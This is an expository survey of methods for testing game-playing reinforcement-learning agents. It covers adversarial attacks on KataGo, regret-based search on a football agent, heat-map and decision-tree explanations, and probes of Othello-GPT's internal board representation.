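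The ban on passing created a new weakness in the victim, KataGo. In some positions, whichever side moves first in a certain area loses its stones there, so the right choice is to pass. KataGo, unable to pass, had to move there. Another adversary exploited this weakness but lost to the original KataGo. An investigator who alters a victim to block one exploit should therefore also test any later adversary against the unaltered version.

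### Winning by capturing a ring

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the version that couldn't pass early, they got an adversary with a much more serious exploit. It relies on the looped groups that David Wu says the network misjudges.

A group of stones in Go stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, often with moves so weak that KataGo doesn't answer them. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

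In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the small group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might have found.

More search made this exploit less reliable but didn't stop it. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

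| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

These games were against the unaltered KataGo, so the ban on passing can't explain the results. If each side plays both colours equally often, perfect play averages 0 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore puts KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 visits at about 0.95 or more. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than about 128 visits, KataGo is stronger than any human. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

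The last two rows are less precise. With only 50 games, the true win rate against ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also ran many branches of KataGo's search in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective.

The adversary adapted to victims that searched more. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million, so it had to search further ahead to find the danger. Wang and colleagues took ten decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found that with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. They then gave it a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

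This attack took far more computing than the first. It used 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, although it used less than 2% as many games. Most of that computing went to the victim's search in the later stages. An earlier version that used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo won 94% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits.

The adversary's training history shows how failing to find a weakness can mislead. The adversary first learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, then discovered the ring at around 270 million training steps. It struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps, and the final version had trained for 545 million. An investigator with a slightly smaller budget could easily have stopped at 400 million and reported that ordinary search protected KataGo.

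### Ruling out a stronger player

The adversary's 97% win rate could mean either that it exploits a particular weakness in KataGo or that it is simply better at Go. The small amount of compute used to train it suggests a weakness, but the best evidence for this comes from its games against weak players.

One member of the research team, a novice at Go, beat the ring-making adversary in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary then played over 2,300 games against the public online in a month and received a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. The results form a cycle in which an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally.

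The control's one flaw is that when the adversary played people, its search still predicted that they would reply as KataGo does, which put the adversary at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary also did much worse against some other versions of KataGo.

Wang and colleagues' companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the adversary's games against an opponent using ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. These margins also suggest that the adversary is not good at Go in general, because a player who was would have no reason to stake nearly the whole board on one capture.

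A cycle doesn't always reveal an avoidable fault in the victim. In rock-paper-scissors, the three policies that always play the same move form a cycle, and a player can escape it only by mixing moves unpredictably. But Go has no hidden information or chance, so a perfect player would never lose from a winnable position. Whenever KataGo loses to a beginner-level opponent from such a position, it must have made at least one mistake.

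### Other programs and a human attacker

An exploit might depend on quirks of one set of network weights. To check, the investigator can run the adversary against other programs without further training. Wang and colleagues ran their KataGo adversary against two other very strong Go programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search was also still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

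The finished adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but badly against a very early, weak one. The weak version made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save its ring. It didn't seem to recognise the danger any better than the later one. So an adversary's low win rate against another program isn't enough to show that the program can recognise the trap.

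Stronger evidence came when Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the plan without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs.

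This rules out some explanations that the automatic games leave open, because a person can't reproduce an exact sequence of moves chosen to exploit particular network weights, and had no access to the other programs' outputs. The weakness must be a general one that several independently trained programs share. The person's play also turned the adversary's games into a claim anyone could test, that these programs misjudge groups that form a closed ring.

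### Inside the losing network

In the games it lost, KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when the ring had been beyond saving for some time. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually. KataGo was misjudging its chances, because a player with accurate estimates should lose only about 1% of such games, and KataGo lost nearly all of them.

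An investigator can apply the same check to any lost game by comparing the last move at which the victim could still have won with the move at which its value estimate began to predict a loss. A stronger referee or a human expert has to identify the first of these moves. If the estimate began to predict a loss while the victim could still have won, the victim detected the danger but responded badly. If it did so only long afterwards, the evaluation is more likely to be at fault.

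Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that react to rings. They used pairs of positions that differed only in the colour or place of one or two stones. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other had a broken one, but the best move, the safety of every group and the player in the lead were the same in both. Any large difference in the network's activations would therefore relate to the ring and not to the state of the game.

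The network passes each position through about 40 layers. The two positions produced fairly similar activations up to layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand and in one from a real game. They differed less when the ring was in no danger. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an unrelated stone, these channels showed no unusual difference.

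Wu has suggested that KataGo may overcount the liberties of a group that forms a ring. Its network passes information from each point of the board to its neighbours, so it may add up a group's liberties by following the connected stones. In a ring, the count could go round repeatedly and include the same liberties more than once, because the network would have no way to detect the repeats. The group would then look safe. This would explain why KataGo is so confident, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

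The layer-26 result also rests on only a handful of positions, which the researchers chose themselves. Other measurements showed that a later network, which had trained on ring positions, began to differ from the original at around layers 16 to 22, so the channels at layer 26 may only pass on an earlier error. Nobody changed these channels to see whether KataGo's move changed too, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that tracked the cheese in their maze network. A suitable test would be to copy the channels' activations from the broken ring into the complete one. If KataGo then defended the ring, the channels would be part of the cause of its mistake.

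### Cheaper searches

Few investigators have thousands of processor days to train an opponent, but some useful opponents need no training. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple Go programs: one played random legal moves, one played random moves near the edge, one followed a spiral, and one mirrored the opponent's moves. A fairly advanced KataGo network from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to the first two when it played without search. Against the strongest network, the edge player won 45% of its games as White. All four programs became ineffective once the victim had 4 visits per move. Running such programs first will catch gross failures with little computation and show how much of a trained adversary's success depended on training.

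Another option is to search for positions that the agent plays badly, rather than for an opponent that exploits it. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team in simulated eleven-a-side football. Each position consists of the coordinates of the ball and 20 players.

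The method needs some way to tell a position that TiZero plays badly from one that is hopeless for anyone. It uses 51 other policies for comparison: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. For each position θ, it calculates

regret(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V is the average result for the first team named, with 1 for scoring the first goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. Suppose that a reference team scores in three of four attempts against TiZero and nothing happens in the fourth, while TiZero in the same place scores once and concedes once. The regret is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. Since the reference may itself be far from perfect, this is a lower bound on how much a perfect team could have improved on TiZero's play.

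A search for only the highest regret might return many versions of the same mistake. To find weaknesses across the whole pitch, MADRID divides it into 160 areas by the location of the ball and stores the highest-regret position it has found for each combination of area and reference policy. It repeatedly takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and keeps the new version if its regret is higher.

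Samvelyan and colleagues found that TiZero was often ineffective close to the opponent's goal, coped badly with the offside rule and sometimes scored own goals. Weaker teams did better from the same positions, so the difficulty of the positions can't fully explain these failures. However, the search places players freely, and some of its arrangements might never come up in a match. An adversary that had to reach them by playing would give a better idea of how much they matter in practice.

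The estimates also come from only four repetitions, so a search that keeps the highest values will keep some that were lucky. Imagine positions where TiZero and the reference are equally good and each scores half the time, with no other goals. In about one position out of 256, the reference will score in all four repetitions and TiZero in none. Among 10,000 such positions, about 39 would show the maximum regret of 1 by chance. Before reporting a position as a weakness, an investigator should replay it many times and estimate its regret from the new games alone.

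### Taking legal moves away

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested a different kind of adversary that removes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. Most of the tests used Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, two betting rounds and three actions. In the largest version, with 40 cards, the victim normally lost 0.09 chips per hand. It lost 0.63 when moves were removed at random and 3.00 when a trained adversary chose which to remove.

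Kujur concludes that agents trained by self-play are brittle to this kind of attack. The attack is a fair test of brittleness only if a sound player would have done better with the same moves missing, and one of Kujur's controls suggests it would not have. The figures are for the six-card game.

| When the victim met the restrictions | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the final test | −0.58 |
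| In continued training and the test | −2.65 |
| In new training from scratch and the test | −2.71 |

A new agent trained only on the restricted game lost just as much as the old one. By the standard that applies to any altered game, this means the restrictions made the task harder, so most of the loss doesn't count as brittleness. The loss in the second row was probably smaller because the opponent had not yet learned to exploit the missing moves.

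Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, shows why training didn't help. Each player holds one of three cards and has only two options at each turn, so removing one option leaves no choice. The adversary learned to force the victim to call a bet with the jack, the worst card, and fold the king, the best, and no policy can play well under those conditions.

The experiment is still useful for finding the decisions that matter most. Forcing a move in situation h costs the victim approximately

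ρ(h) × [Q(h, best move) − Q(h, forced move)],

where ρ(h) is how often the situation arises and Q is the expected result after a move. A forced move that costs 3 chips in 10% of hands lowers the average by 0.3. When Kujur removed moves at random in the same number of situations as the adversary had chosen, the victim lost 1.03 chips per hand instead of 2.32, so the choice of situations made a large difference. An investigator with a limited budget could examine those situations first.

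A fairer version would remove a move only where another is equally good, and would tell the agent which moves remain. The opening position of seven-heap Nim has three winning moves, so the investigator could prohibit the agent's favourite and see whether it finds another. An agent that knew the rule would lose nothing. In games without such positions, the investigator can subtract the agent's result from the best result any player could get under the same restrictions, and attribute only that difference to the agent.

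### Unfamiliar partners

A policy can also depend on the habits of its teammates. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players try to lay cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a small number of hints. Two copies of an agent that train together can develop any meaning for a hint. Suppose that a hint about red comes to mean "play your newest card" in half of all training runs and "discard it" in the other half. An agent might score a perfect 25 with a copy of itself or another agent from its group, but only 5 with an agent from the other group. If the investigator pairs agents from separate runs at random, the average score will be about 15, which reveals a problem that games between copies would not show.

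Gleave and colleagues cite Lanctot and others, who showed that agents can adapt so closely to those they trained with that they fail with new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues similarly suggest that when all the players on a football team share one network, their detailed coordination may suit only the conditions they trained in.

Exploitability is the wrong measure for cooperative games, because a partner who throws away every useful card will ruin any team's score, however good the other player is. Gleave and colleagues restricted their method to zero-sum games for this reason. A better approach is to borrow MADRID's comparison and look for partners with whom other agents do well but the agent being tested does badly, since the other agents' results show that the partner is competent.

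Even so, an agent can't reasonably be expected to guess the meaning of an arbitrary, unexplained signal. The cooking game Overcooked allows a test that depends less on such signals. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, and an agent may learn to walk a fixed route because its partner always steps aside at the same moment. If a new partner stands still in the doorway, the agent can see the obstacle, and there may be another way round. An agent that keeps pushing against the new partner is relying on its old partner's habit of stepping aside. The investigator can confirm this by replacing the new partner with a box in the same place. If the agent walks round the box, it can take the other route and fails to do so only when a partner is in the way.

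## Reading heat maps and simplified copies of a policy

An investigator who edits a game to test a policy has to suspect a cue before changing it, whereas a trained adversary can find a weakness that nobody suspected. These suspicions often come from heat maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect a network's output, or from simplified copies of the policy that people can read. Both can give convincing but wrong explanations of the network's behavior.

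### What a heat map measures

There are two main ways to make a heat map, or saliency map. The gradient method calculates how fast an output, such as the network's score for "move up", changes with each pixel. This is quick, but the most influential change may be a faint speckle that could never appear in the game. The other method alters part of the picture and measures the effect on the output.

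Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch at a time. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades out around it, the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The brightness of the map at that point is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

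where u lists the network's raw scores for the possible actions, before it turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues drew a second map for the value estimate in the same way.

Suppose the raw scores for up, stay and down are 2, 0 and −1. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0 and 0, the brightness at the ball is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner only lowers the first score to 1.8, the brightness there is 0.02. The ball therefore matters more at that moment, but the map doesn't show which action gained from the blur. A blur that raised all three scores by 1 would produce a brightness of 1.5, even though the move probabilities wouldn't change.

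Dark areas are just as easy to misread. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and they took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against that one opponent. That may be right, but the blur affected only the latest frame and the agent had a memory, so it could still have known from earlier frames where the ball was heading.

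They did run one test in which the right answer was known. They trained agents to imitate an expert and coded the expert's preferred move in a few pixels at the top of the screen, while control agents saw random values there. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games. Of 31 students who compared two such agents playing Breakout, 11 judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy before seeing the maps, and 18 did afterwards. This cue was unusually easy to expose because it occupied its own area of the screen and had no role in the game. Viewers would have no such reason to be suspicious of a map that highlights the paddle in Pong.

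### Testing what a map suggests

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used these maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. In one of those, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without collecting it.

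Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar (a maze game with enemies to avoid) rewritten so that they could edit the game's state directly. These edits, unlike a blur, produce pictures that the game could really show.

| What the map suggested | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Move the bricks sideways, tunnel included | The brightness depended on where the tunnel was |
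| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the score's brightness hardly changed |
| The Amidar agent spots nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies nearer or farther away | The brightness of an enemy had almost nothing to do with its distance |

None of the three claims held as stated. Atrey and colleagues did not test the other 43 claims in the survey, so those may still be true. The Breakout result is also less decisive than it looks, because they measured how the map changed and not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels.

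The Amidar score is the most instructive case. The heat map correctly highlighted it, because changing the score made the agent do worse even though the score has no bearing on play. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much it mattered. Across the three kinds of map tested, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness never exceeded 0.29, which leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

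A heat map can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires altering the game. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in advance what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. One claim in their survey was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. No experiment could refute that claim. A testable version would be that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place.

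### How researchers now judge explanations

Heat maps are still popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under that heading, and most of the experiments used Atari games. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually score an explanation by removing the features it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. They treat a larger fall as a sign of a more faithful explanation.

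This is a weak standard for finding shortcuts. A Pong map that lights up the ball and both paddles would score very well, because no agent could play without them, but viewers would think the agent tracks the ball whether or not it does. Comparing maps with human eye movements has the same problem. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 experiment in which agents' attention moved closer to human gaze as their play improved. However, an agent can attend to the same places as people and use the information there differently.

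Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the field lacks complex systems with known inner workings on which to check its methods. They point to a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The results looked meaningful but didn't recover how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console, which uses a version of the same chip, as a program that supports gradient methods. It matches a reference emulator exactly on 64 games, so a tester can use a method to identify which byte of memory produced a pixel and then check the result. Their first study shows only that such checks are feasible. The checks test explanations of the console, so a method that passes will still need testing on trained players.

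*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) comes closer to following the rule of testing with an altered game. Its benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game, and turns each explanation of an agent's behaviour into five hypotheses that a tester can verify. The tests can edit the game, for instance by changing one square to grass or giving the player six pieces of wood. A vague explanation could still do well if its hypotheses are easy, so a tester should also check how many would be true of any competent agent.

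### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something readable. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether the ball's height is above 80, and every path through it ends in a move. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that fits such a tree to a network's moves:

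1. Let the network play, and record its move in each position.
2. Fit a tree to the records, with more weight on positions where a bad move is costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each position that comes up.
4. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step matters because the tree's mistakes lead to positions that the network would never have got into. The weight in the second step is

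w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

the difference between the network's expected result from position s and the result after the worst possible move. A position where the worst move costs 5 points therefore counts 50 times as much as one where it costs 0.1. In Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for a method that treated all disagreements alike.

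Bastani and colleagues also prove that agreement with the expert can rank a worse copy above a better one. In their example, an expert walks left along a row of squares and steps down at one square to collect a large prize. A copy that always walks left agrees with the expert everywhere except at that square, but wins nothing. Another copy always walks right and disagrees almost everywhere, but it collects a prize nearly as large at the other end.

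Good copies are often too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reader can trace any single decision through a large VIPER tree, but nobody could work through the whole policy by hand. Limiting the tree's size can make it perform much worse. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which used size-limited trees, the copy of a network that balances a pole on a cart scored 488 against the original's 500, but the copy for a simulated two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree outscored its network, 233 to 149. A higher score is useful if the tree will replace the network, but unless the gap is luck, the tree can't be making the same decisions as the network it is supposed to explain.

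A tree also can't show that a policy relies on something missing from the tree's inputs. The network that Bastani and colleagues copied for Atari Pong took the whole screen as input, while the tree received only numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as later agents of the same type did, the tree could not have shown it.

### The rare positions that a copy gets wrong

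The main error in using a simplified copy is to assume that high overall agreement extends to the positions where the original fails. Suppose a network and its copy choose the same move in 98% of 10,000 ordinary positions and differ in the other 200. If the network blunders in 100 of the 10,000, all 100 could be among those 200. The copy might play them all correctly, and someone who studied the copy would not find the weakness.

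In general, if the overall agreement is *a* and some kind of position makes up a proportion *r* of the sample, the agreement on that kind of position is at least

1 − (1 − a) / r.

If the copy agrees with the network on 98% of the sample, it must agree on at least 60% of any group of positions that makes up 5% of the sample, but it could disagree on every position in a group that makes up 2% or less. To be sure that the copy repeats at least 90 of the network's 100 blunders in a sample of 10,000 positions, the investigator would need overall agreement of 99.9%. Positions with ring-shaped groups in Go are probably much rarer than one in 100, so even 99.9% would not be enough for them. It is better to collect positions where the network is known to fail and measure agreement on those separately.

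A copy can also have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and copied it into a tree with 31 nodes. Both the network and the tree had perfect records. They used a program that checks logical constraints to search for a starting state from which the tree could lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault.

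Because the tree was readable, Bastani and colleagues could trace the fault to a region where it chose a clearly bad move, and they added one node at the top to choose a safer move. The checker then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from any of the starting states they considered. The proof is far stronger evidence than any number of games, but it applies only to the tree, so anyone who wants its benefit has to use the tree to play. They had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

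### Agents built on named objects

Designers can also build an agent whose decisions pass through concepts people understand, instead of copying a finished network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) calls such agents SCoBots. One component lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. Fixed formulas then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns to choose moves from these numbers alone, and VIPER turns that network into a decision tree.

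The tree revealed the shortcut in Pong, because it chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check whether this could work, Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They suggest that the paddle may even be more reliable than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

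The tree suggested a specific hypothesis that could be tested by altering the game, but it proved nothing about ordinary agents that learn from pixels, whose heat maps looked sensible. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

Named inputs also make some shortcuts easy to remove. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play whether the opponent's paddle was visible or hidden. The new agents scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position, so agents did not need the shortcut to score well.

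Other corrections need more care. In Skiing, the player should pass between pairs of flags, but the reward for doing so comes only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they had to add another reward for speed. Removing inputs can also do harm. In Boxing, agents scored 97.1 with every concept available and 69.0 after people removed those they considered unimportant, including the objects' previous positions. This suggests that some of the removed concepts were useful.

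The method depends on the right list of concepts. Delfosse and colleagues extracted the objects almost perfectly from the console's memory, although *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) has since replaced this step with a detector that learns without labelled examples. Some games require information about more than objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a list of ghosts and their distances doesn't include the positions of the maze walls.

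## Testing whether a network uses the board state that can be read from it

Heat maps and decision trees describe how a policy responds to its inputs. Researchers can also look inside the network for a record of the game's state, such as whose disc is on each square, and test whether the network's moves depend on that record. If they do, the network has at least part of a world model, an internal representation of the game's state and of how moves change it. Such a network is more likely to cope with unfamiliar positions than one that has only learned which moves tend to follow which.

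Investigators look for the record with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the rest of the network may ignore it. Finding out takes a causal intervention, which means changing an activation to see whether the move changes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese in their maze network. The full test has five steps:

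1. Run the network on many games, and record its activations at one layer along with the true board after each move.
2. Train the probe on some of the games and measure its accuracy on the others.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network. If either probe does just as well, the network's training did not create the record.
4. Edit the activations until the probe reports a different board, then let the network finish its calculation.
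5. Compare the resulting moves with those the rules allow on the edited board, and with those the network chose before the edit.

### A network that never sees the board

Most of this research uses Othello, a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, then flips the trapped discs. A move that flips nothing is illegal.

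In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far, with no information that there is a board, which squares are neighbours, or that discs flip. It is trained to predict a legal next move, so it doesn't learn to play well.

On new games, Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that opened at C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate on games that did open at C5 was still only 0.02%, which memorisation can't explain.

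For each square, their simplest probe calculates

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of 512 activations after a given layer and W holds the weights that the probe learns. The product Wx gives one score each for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This linear probe misread more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% it misread in an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer did far better. At its best it misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in the untrained network. The second figure matters because a flexible probe might be able to work out the board from the moves by itself. If so, it should have done well on the untrained network too, whose activations still carry some information about the moves.

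To edit the board, Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activations:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the investigator wants, and α sets the size of each adjustment. Editing one layer is not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer changed the edited disc back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

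### Flipping one disc by hand

At the start of the game, black discs are on D4 and E5, and white discs are on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. It is now White's turn. Suppose an investigator edits the activations so that the probe classifies D5 as white again, with everything else unchanged.

| Board | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
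|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after C5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited | C5, D4, E5 | D5, E4 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 was legal only because it trapped D5 on the diagonal to E4, so it traps nothing once D5 is white. Three other moves become legal because each traps a black disc against D5: B5 traps C5, D3 traps D4, and F5 traps E5. A network that uses the edited board should therefore stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. The new predictions are better evidence than the loss of C6, which could also happen if the edit merely damaged the network.

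Black's first move always flips a disc, so the edited board could never come up in a real game. The network therefore can't have memorised what follows that board.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 such edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each edited board, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made a mistake in at most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the unreachable ones.

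### Mine and yours

The linear probe failed because it was trained to predict the wrong quantity. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer. A baseline that predicted the most common state of each square at that point in the game got 61.8%.

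The 75% is about what a probe would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the colours of the rest, since around half the squares are occupied on average. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe also has to track whose turn it is and reverse its answer on every other move, which no weighted sum can do. Ownership is the more useful description for a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn, but an investigator who tests only for colours could easily conclude that the network has no simple record of the board.

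The new probe also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of its "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, matching the older method.

Yet the board doesn't account for everything the network does. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits after the 30th move still worked, though, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may first compute a rough estimate of the legal moves and then refine it using the board, or it may have separate mechanisms that each find the legal moves.

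### A board computed by many local rules

How the network works out the board is a separate question. Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person replaying the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one rule that the network appears to use to estimate who owns a disc. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning owned by the player who just moved. The four squares lie in a line, and D4 is occupied from the start of the game, so the move has probably trapped the discs in between. But if B4 already belonged to the player who moved, nothing in that line flips. If the disc on C4 belongs to the other player, the rule then pushes the estimate for C4 the wrong way, and other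 parts of the network have to outweigh it.

A 2024 interim report proposed, as a best guess, that Othello-GPT computes the whole board by adding up many rules like this one, though its evidence could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that a neuron becomes active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "theirs" and the one beyond it is "mine", which makes a move to the empty square legal.

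They then tested whether these neurons affect the network's predictions. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons associated with the first. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where only the first pattern was present, and in 7.9% of positions where only the second was. The neurons clearly affect predictions when their own pattern is present. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions with only the first pattern, so the search must have missed other mechanisms.

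Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a reply to the 2024 report, offers one candidate. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Trees used to look for local rules would not find these circuits. The evidence so far supports many local rules and some broader mechanisms, but nobody has yet established how much of the board state depends on each.

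Even a network made entirely of local rules would not necessarily be brittle. An ordinary Othello program also checks one square and one direction at a time. Its checks are reliable because together they cover every case, whereas a network's rules might miss some.

### How a world model and heuristics can coexist

Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the term "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that an investigator can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input that the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network up to some layer. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified description φ(w) of the world from the activations at that layer:

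g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. In Othello-GPT, w is the position, α(w) is the list of moves, and φ(w) labels each square as mine, yours or empty.

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the description from the input | Holds for who owns each disc, but not for which squares are empty, since the list of moves shows that directly |
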